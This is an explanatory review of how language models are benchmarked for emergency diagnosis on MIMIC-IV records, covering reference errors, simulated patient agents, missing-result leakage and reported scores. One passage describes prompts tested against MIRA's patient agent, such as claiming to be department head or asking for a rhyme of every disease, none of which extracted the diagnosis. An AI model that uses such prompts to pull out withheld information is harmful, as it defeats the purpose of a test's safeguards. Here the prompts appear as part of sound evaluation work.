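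The physicians accepted both diagnoses in 81.8% of the cases. In 4.4%, or eight cases, they accepted only the model's. In the remaining 13.8%, they accepted only the record's diagnosis or neither.

At least 4.4% of the references in this sample were therefore invalid in the physicians' view, so a model that always agreed with the physicians would score no higher than about 95.6%. This estimate is based on only eight cases, and the second round oversampled some diseases, so the figure for the whole test could differ by several points. Small gaps between models fall within that uncertainty. For example, the best local model that Zhang and colleagues tried scored 0.7 points below the commercial one.

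The physicians doing the review had no account of the patient besides the text, so they could detect a wrong reference only when it didn't fit the text, as with the diverticulitis code. They would have accepted "appendicitis" for the woman with the burst cyst, because it fit the text. The true share of wrong references is therefore probably higher than the review found.

### Marking by text and marking by model

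Researchers also have to decide when two differently worded diagnoses count as the same. The simplest method is to search the answer for the right words, as Schwethelm and colleagues do. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It works because their model chooses from a list of names, although the search could still match the wrong name in a final line such as "appendicitis unlikely, probably colitis", which contains two of them.

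Without a list, a strict rule fails answers that any doctor would accept. Schwethelm and colleagues tested this without a model by matching doctors' written diagnoses against the official titles of the codes assigned to the same stay. Only 4.32% matched exactly. After they expanded abbreviations such as "HTN" for hypertension and removed filler such as "unspecified", 15.79% matched. When they also accepted titles with similar wording, the share rose to 44.87%. The doctors' measured agreement with their own hospital's codes therefore depended mostly on the matching rule. However, a rule loose enough to forgive a missing word may also accept "chronic pancreatitis" for "acute pancreatitis".

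MIMIC-CDM accepts a set of terms for each disease and tolerates some differences in spelling. Another option is to ask a second language model whether the model's diagnosis and the reference diagnosis are clinically equivalent. Zhang and colleagues marked one run of 2,400 MIMIC-CDM cases both ways. The two methods agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), and the resulting accuracy did not differ significantly. The choice of marking method therefore hardly matters for four common diseases with well-known names, but it probably matters more for open-ended tests with hundreds of possible answers.

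The marking model and the physicians agreed on whether the system's diagnosis was correct in 167 of the 181 reviewed cases (92.3%). The other 14 are not all marking errors. The marking model was given only the system's diagnosis and the record's, so it probably marked the system's wrong, as intended, in the eight cases where the physicians accepted the system's diagnosis and rejected the record's.

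A marking model may also give higher marks to answers that resemble its own. The same referee for *Nature* raised this about MIRA, whose answers were both written and marked by GPT-4o. Ferber and colleagues had a board-certified physician recheck samples of the marks, and reported very high agreement and no tendency to favour either MIRA or the human doctors.

### Expert judgement as a replacement

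The referee suggested another way to set the reference diagnosis, which is to have a panel of independent emergency physicians agree on it using only the data from the patient's first presentation. The answer would then not benefit from hindsight. The panel could also list two diseases when a patient has two, and name a condition that has no code of its own.

Ferber and colleagues had one physician read the presentation data for 90 cases, and the physician agreed with the record's diagnosis in all of them. This supports the recorded diagnoses for those 90 cases, but their emergency and discharge diagnoses already matched, and reviewers had confirmed that the evidence was complete. A single physician also can't show how much a panel would disagree.

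In the study by Gaber and colleagues, the pairs of clinicians who checked the automatic marks disagreed with each other on about a quarter of them. Researchers often resolve such disagreements by discussion or drop the case. Yang and colleagues, for example, dropped codes on which their annotators could not reach a clear decision. Dropping cases makes the reference cleaner but also removes the most ambiguous patients.

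Physician review is also slow. Zhang and colleagues' review of 181 cases took at least 492 separate readings. Having three physicians read each of Schwethelm and colleagues' 10,000 cases would take 30,000 readings, or 5,000 hours at an assumed ten minutes each. That is about three years of full-time work for one doctor. A more realistic plan is to have a panel review a random sample, use it to estimate e, and keep the hospital's diagnosis for the rest.

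A panel of experts would still read the history as the junior doctor wrote it, so its answer would depend on her account. The panel could also be wrong when the hospital was right. If a surgeon finds a twisted ovary, that is better evidence than the opinion of five experts who read the previous night's notes and suspected appendicitis. The panel's consensus would still be the fairer standard for a model that had to answer that night, provided it included every diagnosis the experts considered reasonable. For the woman at midnight, it would probably have included both appendicitis and a twisted ovary.

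## Replaying a finished record as if the patient were present

An emergency doctor can ask a patient another question, press on her abdomen again or order a different scan. Researchers testing whether a model would do these things have only the record of what other people did. So when the model requests a finding in the information-gathering setting, it gets the stored result as if it were new, or a message that the result is unavailable.

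The wording of the message varies. A model in Schwethelm and colleagues' benchmark might read "The lab cannot perform the troponin test for this patient." Ferber and colleagues' system, MIRA, gets "N/A" or a similar line. The first message isn't quite true, since the lab could have measured troponin if a doctor had ordered it.

### One appendicitis case, replayed

The table shows the invented woman's case in a test like MIRA's, with the steps in the order that Ferber and colleagues found typical of MIRA in appendicitis.

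| The model's request | What it receives | What happened that night |
|---|---|---|
| Opening information | "abd pain", from triage | The triage nurse typed this |
| What is wrong? | Pain since yesterday, first around the navel, now on the lower right | She began with the fish and said it hurt "all over" |
| Any diarrhoea? | No | Two loose stools that afternoon |
| Anything similar in the family? | No | Her sister had the same pain from a cyst |
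| Examine the abdomen | Tender in RLQ, positive Rovsing's sign | A soft abdomen and a wince, then tight muscles two hours later |
| White cells and C-reactive protein | White cells raised, C-reactive protein unavailable | Nobody ordered C-reactive protein |
| Urine test | A few white cells | The same |
| Pelvic ultrasound | Unavailable | Nobody ordered one |
| CT of the abdomen | Dilated appendix, hazy fat, ovarian cyst | The same, with the radiologist's conclusion |
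| Remove the appendix and admit | The case ends | Surgeons operated before dawn |

The laboratory and scan results in the replay are close to what the emergency doctor had. The answers about the patient's illness are much tidier than the ones she gave, and two of the replay's answers are false.

The examination also differs from one at the bedside, because a model that requests it again gets the same sentence however long it waits. Treatment has no effect either, so a model that gives antibiotics and waits will get the same white-cell count as before.

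### How MIRA works

Ferber and colleagues published MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) in *Nature* in June 2026, with results on 574 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV. The set has 148 patients with appendicitis, 129 with cholecystitis, 90 with a blood clot in the lung, 54 with diverticulitis, 52 with pancreatitis, 49 with a urinary infection, 29 with pneumonia and 23 with pancreatic cancer.

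In MIRA, a general language model, GPT-4o, talks to the patient and uses the tools. At intervals it calls a second model, o1-preview, to plan the next steps, and GPT-4o is instructed to follow that plan strictly. Both models date from 2024. Five of MIRA's 11 tools request an examination, blood tests, urine tests, microbiology or imaging. The others prescribe drugs, search for procedures, order procedures, call the planning model, open earlier records and admit the patient. Admission ends the case, and after 20 turns of conversation the program forces MIRA to finish.

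Over 80,000 of the more than 85,000 options are codes for operations and other procedures. The options that matter for diagnosis are 246 blood tests, 28 urine tests, 176 microbiology tests, and imaging by type and body region. MIRA can't invent a test, because the program accepts only entries on these lists. It has to request each blood value separately because Ferber and colleagues left out the ready-made panels that hospitals use.

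The tool for earlier records works only in the pancreatic cancer cases. Many of these patients arrived with scans or biopsies from other hospitals, and some came for a planned operation with the diagnosis already confirmed. For them, the test measures how well a model reads records more than how well it diagnoses, but they make up only 4% of the set.

### The audit of the patient agent

Besides the HPI, MIRA's patient agent has a list of the patient's drugs and a page of instructions. It must talk like a layperson and answer open questions in one to three sentences. It must also withhold anything that happened after the conversation would have taken place, such as a scan in the emergency department.

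Ferber and colleagues first checked whether the patient agent gave stable answers. They had a language model reword questions that MIRA and human physicians had asked during the test, then put the new versions to a fresh copy of the agent at the same point in the conversation. A physician compared 622 pairs of answers and judged 99.4% of them consistent. The physician also judged that 99.3% of the original answers agreed with the HPI. A language model acting as a second judge gave slightly lower figures, the lowest being 97.8%.

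MIRA and two groups of physicians had each worked through the same 311 cases, and one physician then read all 933 conversations to check for leaks. The patient agent never revealed the diagnosis or a conclusion that the patient could not yet have known. In 31 conversations (3.3%) it mentioned an earlier work-up, such as a scan before arrival, as a real patient might well do. This happened most often in pancreatic cancer cases, in 22.2% of those conversations.

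Deliberate tricks didn't draw out the diagnosis either. Ferber and colleagues tried 11 prompts on each of 80 cases. In one, the questioner claimed to be the head of the department, and in another, asked for a short rhyme listing every disease that might fit. None of the 880 replies revealed the diagnosis.

This is good evidence that the patient agent's answers stick to the HPI. It can't show that the HPI matches what the patient would have said, because the audit used the HPI as its standard. If the woman's agent described a pain that started at the navel and moved to the right, it would pass every check, although she had never mentioned her navel.

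### A patient who denies what the doctor left out

The patient agent's instructions for filling gaps make this worse. According to the paper's methods section, the agent says it does not know when the history lacks an answer. But the instructions in the supplement by Ferber and colleagues tell it to say this for a missing detail, such as the dose of a drug, and to deny having any symptom that the history doesn't mention.

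The woman's summary omits her loose stools, so her patient agent would deny them. A denial can mislead a model more than a gap in a note does. A reader of the summary can at least notice that it doesn't mention her bowels, but a model that asks the patient agent gets what looks like first-hand evidence that they were normal.

The audit would not have caught this. The automated judge is instructed to count a denial as consistent whenever the HPI doesn't mention the symptom. The published figures don't separate these denials from answers that the text supports, so the 99.3% includes an unknown number of them. Most of these denials will be true, because a thorough doctor asks about many symptoms that the patient turns out not to have. The false ones probably concern details that the writer left out once the diagnosis was known.

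Changing the instruction would only partly help. An agent that answered "I'm not sure" would leave the question open, but real patients usually know whether they have had diarrhoea.

Ferber and colleagues tested whether their simulated patients were too neat. They split what the patient agent said in 80 conversations into 1,344 short statements, and a physician and a language model each judged which ones were relevant to the diagnosis. Fewer than half were relevant in every disease, and 28% were in appendicitis. They concluded that the conversations were not a string of diagnostic clues. However, the irrelevant statements can include simple acknowledgements, and the count doesn't show whether the relevant ones were clearer than a real patient's would be.

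In the appendicitis conversations, all the relevant information had come out by the halfway point. Ferber and colleagues find this plausible because appendicitis often follows a stereotyped pattern, such as pain that moves from the navel to the lower right abdomen. But the conversations were generated from doctors' histories, so we can't tell from them how much of the pattern came from the patients.

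### What an unavailable result gives away

Doctors order tests for reasons, so the list of tests on file is itself information about the patient. *Hidden in plain sight*, by Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), measured this crudely in 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in the fourth class of a standard illness scale had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as those in the first, healthiest class. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) identifies suspicion as a source of bias in laboratory data, because doctors often order a test when they already suspect a problem, and adds that the pattern of missing values may carry clinical information.

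In a replayed case, the model can learn from which tests the doctors ordered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 women come in with abdominal pain and 50 of them have an ovarian problem. Doctors order a pelvic ultrasound for 30 of those 50 and for 35 of the other 350. Before any test, a woman's chance of an ovarian problem is 12.5%. If the model asks for the ultrasound and finds none in the record, the chance falls to 6% (20 of 335). If the record has one, the chance rises to 46% (30 of 65) before the model reads the report. With a real patient, the model's order would have produced a scan in either case, so it would not have had this clue.

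In one example from the supplement to the MIRA paper, MIRA requested a long list of blood tests for a patient with cough, breathlessness and fever, and received "N/A" for three of them. One was D-dimer, which doctors use to help rule out blood clots. The missing result is weak evidence that nobody was worried about a clot, although the doctors may have gone straight to a scan.

Case selection adds to the effect, because Ferber and colleagues excluded patients without the key imaging for their disease, such as a chest X-ray or CT for pneumonia. The record will therefore nearly always contain a scan of the right region when a model orders imaging for the correct disease, but less often when it orders imaging for a wrong one. A missing scan protects the model from some consequences of its mistake. In a hospital, an unnecessary scan takes time, can expose the patient to radiation, and sometimes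 reveals a harmless abnormality that misleads clinicians.

A model can also make a sensible request and get no result. For example, if it requests an ultrasound of the appendix but the hospital did a CT, it has to try again.

It isn't clear how much models benefit from these gaps. A researcher could find out by giving a model only the list of tests on file, without their results, and asking for the diagnosis. No one seems to have published this check for a MIMIC-IV benchmark.

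A language model can instead invent a plausible result for a test that nobody did. Ferber and colleagues mention that MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft, does this with published case reports. Inventing results hides what the treating doctors suspected, but someone has to check them. A convincing result for a patient who takes 26 drugs would have to reflect all of them, and a small error could affect every later decision.

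The treating doctors' choices are also the standard for judging the model's. Patients in the MIRA set had an average of 36 different blood values on file from the first day. MIRA requested 51.1% of them, compared with 28.3% for a group of four board-certified physicians and 34.6% for a second group of six doctors, four of them still in training. One referee thought MIRA might have a lower threshold for testing. Ferber and colleagues replied that it still ordered less than the hospital had, and that the extra requests were cheap blood tests, not scans.

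The interface probably explains some of the gap, because the physicians had to tick each blood value separately, but at work they can order a full blood count with one click. Ferber and colleagues also acknowledge that some recorded values came from routine panels that not every patient needed, so requesting more of them isn't always better care.

Two of MIRA's developers have since co-written *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, 2026), which calls for benchmarks that assess clinical reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as the final answer. A replayed record can support only part of such an assessment, because it contains no results for tests that the hospital's doctors decided against.

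### The referees' objections

*Nature* published the reviews and replies with the paper, in a *Peer Review File* covering four rounds. The referees praised the engineering and the attempt to cover a whole emergency visit. Most of their doubts about realism came from the use of old records.

The second referee wrote that a patient agent built from the HPI turned history-taking into information extraction, whereas clinicians have to gather information under uncertainty. The referee suggested trained actors instead, and in the next round called the agent a "perfect historian". Ferber and colleagues answered that a simulated patient made the test repeatable and allowed many more cases. They used 574, while a study of AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, used actors for 159. They added that actors also work from scripts, which sometimes include the diagnosis.

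They also pointed out that there is no agreed measure of how coherent real patients are, and that doctors shape real histories too. They cited research in which emergency patients spoke for about 12 seconds on average before someone interrupted them. This is a fair point about emergency departments, but there the doctor who interrupts also has to make the diagnosis, and may cut off something important. The model can't make that mistake in the replay.

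In response to the same referee, Ferber and colleagues tested MIRA on altered patients. In separate runs, the patient agent was anxious, was convinced of being healthy, was convinced of having cancer, spoke only German, spoke only French, or was of a different sex. Accuracy on 80 cases fell by 1.2 to 10.0 percentage points. The largest drop, from changing the patient's sex, was not statistically significant after correction for testing six conditions.

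Ferber and colleagues describe MIRA's performance as stable, but with only 80 cases per condition, a real drop of several points could easily go unnoticed. Most of the changes affected how the patient talked, not the medical facts, so they did not test the effect of missing or irrelevant details in the history.

Their last argument was that any remaining neatness helped MIRA and the physicians equally, because both questioned the same patient agent. But the chat format may still put physicians at a greater disadvantage, because they lose the patient's face, voice and posture, which GPT-4o was never going to use. The third referee made a related point, that the task suited an AI agent better than a human. MIRA's diagnoses matched the record more often than the physicians' did, but that comparison holds only for this kind of chat.

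The first referee objected that the setting was static and sanitised, with no delays, no limits on resources and no ambiguous data. Ferber and colleagues defended "N/A" as a deliberate safeguard, arguing that it forces the model to go on without a result or find another route, as a doctor must when a laboratory machine is down. The comparison is imperfect because a machine breaks down regardless of what is wrong with the patient, while the results missing from MIMIC-IV depend on what the doctors suspected. The referee had proposed that a clinician play the hospital's computer system, adding delays and supplying realistic results for tests nobody had done. Ferber and colleagues left that for a later study.

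The third referee was concerned that Ferber and colleagues had removed ambiguous patients. The team replied that two physicians had reviewed 600 cases and excluded only 26, all because crucial information was missing. For instance, some pneumonia patients had come from another hospital, and their X-rays from there never reached the Boston system. Fifteen of the 26 had cholecystitis.

The reply is accurate about those 26, but most of the selection happened earlier, when filters removed patients without key tests on file and those whose emergency and discharge diagnoses differed. The two physicians also knew the recorded diagnosis when they judged whether the first day's data could support it, which can make a case look easier than it was.

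Referees also noted that every patient in the set had been admitted to hospital. In response, Ferber and colleagues constructed 80 extra cases from MIMIC-IV templates under a physician's supervision, half with pneumonia and half with a blood clot in the lung. They asked a modified MIRA whether to admit each patient. It admitted all 38 who needed admission, but also 9 of the 42 who could safely have gone home (6 of the 20 with a clot and 3 of the 22 with pneumonia).

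These results suggest that MIRA errs on the side of caution, which is usually the better error for those two diseases. But the histories and results were partly made up, and every patient still had a potentially serious illness.

The published paper lists as a limitation that the patient agent's speech may be more structured than real patients' speech, with fewer omissions and inconsistencies. The second referee recommended publication but thought that only a prospective trial, in which researchers follow new patients as they arrive, could fully remove the problem.

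### Written cases turned into dialogue

Other researchers have built similar conversations from other material. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026), which had already circulated as a preprint in 2024, uses four language models. One plays the doctor, one plays the patient, one reports test results and one moderates. The doctor has up to 20 turns and must then give a diagnosis in its own words. Ferber and colleagues took the term "agent" for their simulated patient from *AgentClinic*.

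*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) ran newer systems on three sets of AgentClinic cases: 214 from medical exam questions, 120 image-based cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and 200 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV. The researchers had Llama 4 rewrite the MIMIC-IV records into the required format and checked the results by hand. GPT-4o-mini then played the patient. A remark from one of these simulated patients has therefore passed through the treating doctors and two language models before it reaches the model being tested.

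CRAFT-MD, a similar framework, tests whether a model can lead a clinical conversation, collect a complete history and reach the right diagnosis, according to *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence*. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* (2026) repeated the test with questions from neurosurgical board exams. Accuracy fell when models had to obtain the facts by conversation instead of reading a finished case, and improved when they had structured access to objective clinical data. The researchers also varied how conscious the simulated patients were, since some neurosurgical patients can't describe their condition clearly.

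A drop of this kind shows a weakness that a full-information test would miss. The facts were available, and the model could use them when it was given them all, but when it had to ask for them, it didn't ask the right questions or didn't put the answers together.

The drop doesn't show how a model would handle a patient's own account. Board exam writers usually include each detail for a reason, so a model that asks enough questions ends up with a neat case that has few details like the fish.

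## What models have scored, and what changes when the record is altered

Models now diagnose most MIMIC-IV test cases correctly. On MIMIC-CDM, the best model in the original 2024 study got a little over half of the cases right when it had to gather the evidence itself. By September 2026, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, got 83.8% right. Better models account for most of that rise, but every score also depends on which patients the researchers chose, how they marked the answers and what the models may have seen in training. Several groups have altered what a model reads to see whether its answers change. These experiments come close to measuring the effect of clinician filtering, but none isolates it.

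### Llama 2 and four doctors

Hager and colleagues ran three general-purpose versions of Llama 2 on all 2,400 patients. Each version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training. The table shows how often the models named the right disease.

| Model | Full information, average | Gathering: appendicitis | Gathering: cholecystitis | Gathering: diverticulitis | Gathering: pancreatitis | Gathering, average |
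|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 74.6% | 33.8% | 34.2% | 39.2% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 82.0% | 48.0% | 45.5% | 44.1% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 78.4% | 47.4% | 44.4% | 45.5% | 53.9% |

The models lost 11 to 13 points when they had to gather the evidence themselves, partly because they often committed to a diagnosis too early. WizardLM asked for the physical examination in only 63.9% of cases, and OASST asked for pancreatic enzymes in 56.5% of pancreatitis cases. The models also made a mistake in requesting an action once every two to four patients, and tried to use a tool that didn't exist once every two to five. Some of the lost points therefore probably reflect trouble with the test's format more than poor medical judgement.

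The averages in the table give the four diseases equal weight, although 40% of the patients have appendicitis, which these models recognised best. Counting every patient equally raises OASST's average from 54.9% to about 60%.

Four hospital doctors read 80 of the cases in the full-information setting, 20 for each disease. The German doctors, who were still in training, averaged 87.5%, and a more senior American scored 92.5%, a difference of four patients. Five versions of Llama 2, including two with extra medical training, scored 16 to 25 points below the doctors' average on the same cases. Most models matched the doctors only on appendicitis, where three of the four doctors got all 20 patients right. Doctors and models read the same clinician-written text, so Llama 2 was clearly worse than a doctor even at interpreting evidence another doctor had already selected.

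### Scores on the same patients in 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested newer models on the same 2,400 patients, using the original marking rule. Qwen-3.5 scored 83.8% and GLM-4.5-Air 81.2%, while the best earlier result for an open-weight model was 70.5%, by Gemma-3. In 2024, Hager and colleagues gave the model the written history at the start, whereas Zhang and colleagues made it question a patient agent in at most ten turns. This change should make the task slightly harder, so it is unlikely to explain the gain. Most of the remaining errors were between diseases that resemble each other, such as pancreatitis and cholecystitis.

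The models were also less accurate for older patients than for younger adults. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether this was because older patients had more complicated cases, because doctors had documented those cases differently, or because the models were biased.

In November 2026, Schwethelm and colleagues published results on their rebuilt full-information version of MIMIC-CDM and on their new information-gathering benchmark with 19 diagnoses.

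| Model | Reasoning | MIMIC-CDM, full information (2,400 cases, 4 diseases) | New benchmark, gathering (10,000 cases, 19 diseases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Minimal | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Minimal | 87.4% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | High | 88.6% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Off | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Off | 90.4% | 83.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | On | 89.3% | 82.6% |
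| Qwen 3.5 2B | Off | 82.0% | 51.3% |

The larger models scored between 82% and 88% on the new benchmark. Each score in the full-information column has a margin of error of just over one point, so another sample of patients could easily change the order of the top few models.

Qwen 3.6's 90.4% falls between the scores of the German and American doctors, but this is weak evidence that the model is as good as a doctor. The doctors read 80 cases split evenly among the four diseases. The model's 2,400 cases include a much larger share of appendicitis, and no doctor read them all.

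### A small model on two different tests

Qwen 3.5 2B has two billion parameters, about a thirty-fifth as many as the Llama 2 models of 2024, yet it scored 82.0% with full information, far above their scores. Its score fell to 51.3% on the new benchmark, which might mean that a small model can interpret evidence but can't collect it.

The two scores don't justify that conclusion, because the tests use different patients and diseases. Always answering "appendicitis" would be right in 40% of MIMIC-CDM cases, while always giving one of the most common diagnoses on the new benchmark would be right in about 7%.

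The small model had trouble with the mechanics of the test. About 31% of its requests repeated an earlier one or exceeded a limit, and another 8% were malformed. It obtained every recommended category of blood result in only 3.2% of pancreatitis cases. Schwethelm and colleagues did not publish a full-information score for the same 10,000 patients, which would show how much of the model's low score came from failing to gather evidence and how much from misinterpreting it.

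For the larger models, making more requests didn't reliably improve accuracy. With more reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made about half as many requests per case (3.7 instead of 7.2), and its accuracy rose by 2.3 points. Qwen 3.6 also made fewer requests when it reasoned, but its accuracy fell by one point.

### MIRA and the physicians

MIRA, which questions a simulated patient and orders its own tests, matched the recorded diagnosis in 88.9% of 574 cases. Ferber and colleagues found that its accuracy varied widely by disease. It was right in 146 of 148 appendicitis cases and 92.3% of pancreatitis cases, but in only 77.6% of urinary infections and 72.4% of pneumonias. Physicians also did worse on the two infections. With only 29 pneumonia cases, one patient changes that score by more than three percentage points.

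Ferber and colleagues compared MIRA with the two groups of physicians on 311 of the cases. The physicians used the same tools through a screen modelled on a hospital's computer system.

| | MIRA | Four board-certified physicians | Six physicians of mixed seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, all 311 cases | 87.8% | 78.1% | 71.1% |
| Correct diagnosis, pancreatitis | 95.2% | 78.6% | 61.9% |
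| Cases with a physical examination requested | 97.1% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| Recorded blood values requested | 51.1% | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| Recorded imaging requested | 55.3% | 61.5% | 62.5% |

MIRA correctly diagnosed about 30 more patients than the board-certified physicians did. Its advantage was largest for pancreatitis and marginal for cholecystitis and blood clots in the lung. It matched the physicians on pancreatic cancer.

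MIRA typically requested seven more of the recorded blood values per patient than the board-certified physicians did. It requested slightly less of the recorded imaging, and its microbiology requests did not reliably differ from theirs. The extra blood tests may explain part of its lead in diagnosing pancreatitis, since a high lipase level is one of the main signs of that disease, but Ferber and colleagues did not test this.

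The choice of physicians matters too. All the board-certified physicians came from one German university hospital, and Germany has no separate specialty of emergency medicine. The mixed group included a radiologist, a cancer and blood specialist, and a newly qualified doctor. Each physician saw a different set of patients, so the study can't show how often two physicians would have disagreed about the same patient.

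MIRA runs on models from 2024, and newer ones have improved little on its test. Zhang and colleagues removed the pancreatic cancer cases, leaving 551 patients with seven diseases, and ran five models through a similar system. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model, scored 90.7%. The four open-weight models ranged from 85.3% (GPT-OSS) to 90.0% (Qwen-3.5). These figures are slightly high because Zhang and colleagues reported each model's best score across randomness settings. Even so, the test seems to leave little room for higher scores, because some of its reference diagnoses are wrong.

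### Removing, reordering and rewording

Hager and colleagues changed the full-information test in several ways to see how steady the Llama 2 models were. In one experiment, the model received the history and only one other kind of evidence, either the examination, the blood results or the imaging reports.

For most diseases, the models did better with one kind of evidence than with all of it. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy rose by 18.5 points on cholecystitis when it was given only imaging, and by 21.6 points on pancreatitis when it was given only blood results. Choosing the most helpful kind of evidence for each disease would have raised average accuracy by 13.4 points for Llama 2 Chat, 6.7 for WizardLM and 3.1 for OASST. Nobody could do this for a real patient, because choosing the right evidence would require already knowing the disease.

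This experiment crudely imitates clinician filtering, since it also shortens the record to what matters. It suggests that these models benefited from selection and might have done worse on a fuller account that included the woman's fish and loose stools. But it removed whole categories of evidence and always kept the history, the part that clinicians shape most. Results may also differ for models that handle long texts better.

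In another experiment, Hager and colleagues gave the models the examination, blood results and imaging in all six possible orders, always after the history. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by 18.0 points between the best and worst order. The largest variation was 7.9 points for OASST and 5.4 for WizardLM, both on cholecystitis. No model's accuracy on appendicitis varied by more than one point. Clinicians also put events in order when they write a history, but the experiment moved only whole sections, so it can't show what would happen if the woman's history began with the fish and mentioned the moving pain last, the order in which she told it.

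Hager and colleagues changed the wording of the models' instructions and left the notes' wording alone. Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" lowered WizardLM's accuracy on cholecystitis by 10.6 points and raised Llama 2 Chat's on diverticulitis by 7.0. Removing the instructions altogether lowered Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by 16.0 points. These results don't directly measure the effect of clinicians' wording, but they show that a single word in the question could have caused differences of several points between the models of 2024.

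### Patients who look alike and patients who don't

In *SUP-MIMIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle misleading evidence. They described each intensive-care patient from MIMIC-IV by 448 measurements and other structured facts, and limited the clinical measurements to the first 24 hours. The model had to say whether the patient had a particular disease from a list of 200.

Yu and colleagues found difficult cases by pairing patients. For each disease, a statistical program picked out the 20 most informative measurements, which they used to calculate how similar any two patients were. They chose pairs of similar patients in which only one had the disease, and pairs of very different patients who both had it. A model got credit for a pair only if it was right about both patients.

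The 13 models got between 20% and 37% of the look-alike pairs right, and GPT-4o did best. Guessing at random would give 25%. The models leaned towards saying that a disease was absent. GPT-4o recognised the disease in 50% of the patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in 85% of those who did not.

Yu and colleagues interpret the low pair scores as inconsistent reasoning that single-case scores don't show. But much of the fall is expected, because a model has to get both patients right to score on a pair. When both patients had the disease, GPT-4o was right about 51.7% of individual patients. If its errors were independent, it would get both right in about 27% of pairs, and it did so in 29.9%. Some questions may also have been unanswerable, because the correct answers were codes the hospital assigned after the stay, while the clinical measurements came from the first day.

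*SUP-MIMIC* has no clinical notes, so it comes closest to testing models without physician-written text. But its patients, diseases and question also differ from those of MIMIC-CDM, so readers cannot attribute a difference in scores to the missing notes. Each pair consists of two real patients, and Yu and colleagues did not insert contradictions into anyone's record or describe the same patient in two ways.

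### A patient agent with no history

Zhang and colleagues altered individual cases, using the 551 patients from their version of MIRA's test. Normally the patient agent answers from the patient's written history. For a stress test, the researchers removed the main complaint, the history and the list of home medications from the agent's instructions. The agent then invented symptoms, which were often incomplete, inconsistent or unrelated to the real illness. The model could still request the real examination, blood results and imaging reports.

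GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. It got 123 cases wrong that it had previously got right, and 11 right that it had previously got wrong.

The model still reached the right diagnosis in 70.2% of cases when the patient's story was fiction, which is as informative as the fall in accuracy. It presumably relied on the examination and the reports, where a phrase such as "dilated appendix" can outweigh almost anything a patient says.

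The stress test replaced the clinician's history with invented symptoms rather than the patient's own account, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the clinician's filtering. It does suggest a rough limit on that effect. Even a rambling account from a real patient contains more truth than invented symptoms, so using one in place of the written history would probably have lowered this model's score by less than 20 points on these seven diseases. The limit applies only to the history, because the stress test didn't change the examination findings and imaging reports, which clinicians also wrote.

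Zhang and colleagues ran each case five times and measured how similar the five diagnoses were. The diagnoses became much less consistent when the history was invented, which could warn a hospital that something was wrong. The probability that the model assigned to its own words was a less reliable warning. In pneumonia, it rose above 0.90 while accuracy fell.

### Telling the story one turn at a time

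Chouayfati and colleagues designed MTDiag to reveal a case gradually, as a patient would. A model trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT writes the patient's lines in advance, one set for each recorded symptom. A second model then chooses a line to answer each question. The lines can be precise or colloquial, and researchers can hide a symptom or add irrelevant remarks.

This design could test part of clinician filtering. A researcher could keep the patient's symptoms fixed and run the case twice, once with "periumbilical pain" and once with "it hurts all over, sort of". Any difference in accuracy would come from the wording. The test would still miss facts that the clinician left out, because for admitted patients the symptoms come largely from the written history.

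Chouayfati and colleagues have not yet run the comparison, and the first release has only a standard set of lines for each symptom. They also propose giving credit for a correct diagnosis only if the model has asked about enough of the relevant symptoms, which would deny credit to a model that guessed correctly from the main complaint. Models will probably score relatively high on the admitted patients, because the set includes them only if an emergency department diagnosis matched a discharge diagnosis. They acknowledge that this may favour the model.

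### Which models may read the notes

Hager and colleagues tested only versions of Llama 2 because the data agreement then barred researchers from sending MIMIC text to outside services, which ruled out OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's medical model, Med-PaLM. They noted that Llama 2 and its medical versions had matched ChatGPT on licensing exams, but the 2024 scores probably still understate what the best models of the time could do.

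Researchers can now use commercial models under certain conditions. Chouayfati and colleagues describe the main one as zero data retention, which means the company running the model doesn't store the text it receives. Schwethelm and colleagues used Gemini through Google's cloud service on these terms, which rule out keeping notes for training or for monitoring abuse. Ferber and colleagues used OpenAI's models and cite a PhysioNet statement on using MIMIC data responsibly with online services. An ordinary chatbot account that saves conversations would not meet the condition. Researchers still may not share the notes with third parties.

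Zero data retention also makes the notes less likely to end up in a model's training data, but this protection depends on thousands of registered users following the rules, and companies don't publish their training sources. Ferber and colleagues therefore suggest treating MIRA's accuracy as a possible upper bound on its accuracy with other patients.

Models are more likely to have seen papers about MIMIC-IV in training than the notes themselves. Meditron, for example, was trained partly on medical papers from PubMed. A model that had learned from the MIMIC-CDM paper which four diseases the dataset covers, and that recognised the style of the notes, would have a much easier task because it could narrow the diagnosis to those four.

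The hospital could check whether a model had seen the public notes in training by testing it on the hospital's unreleased notes from 2020 to 2022. A model that had memorised the public notes would do worse on the unreleased ones. This test would not detect a model that had only learned the list of diseases.

### Why the scores have risen

Most of the rise in scores on MIMIC-CDM comes from better models, because the patients and the marking rule stayed the same. Even with every patient counted equally, scores in the information-gathering setting rose about 23 points from OASST to Qwen-3.5. Some of that gain probably came from skills that have little to do with medicine, since newer models follow instructions more reliably and can take in much longer records than Llama 2 could.

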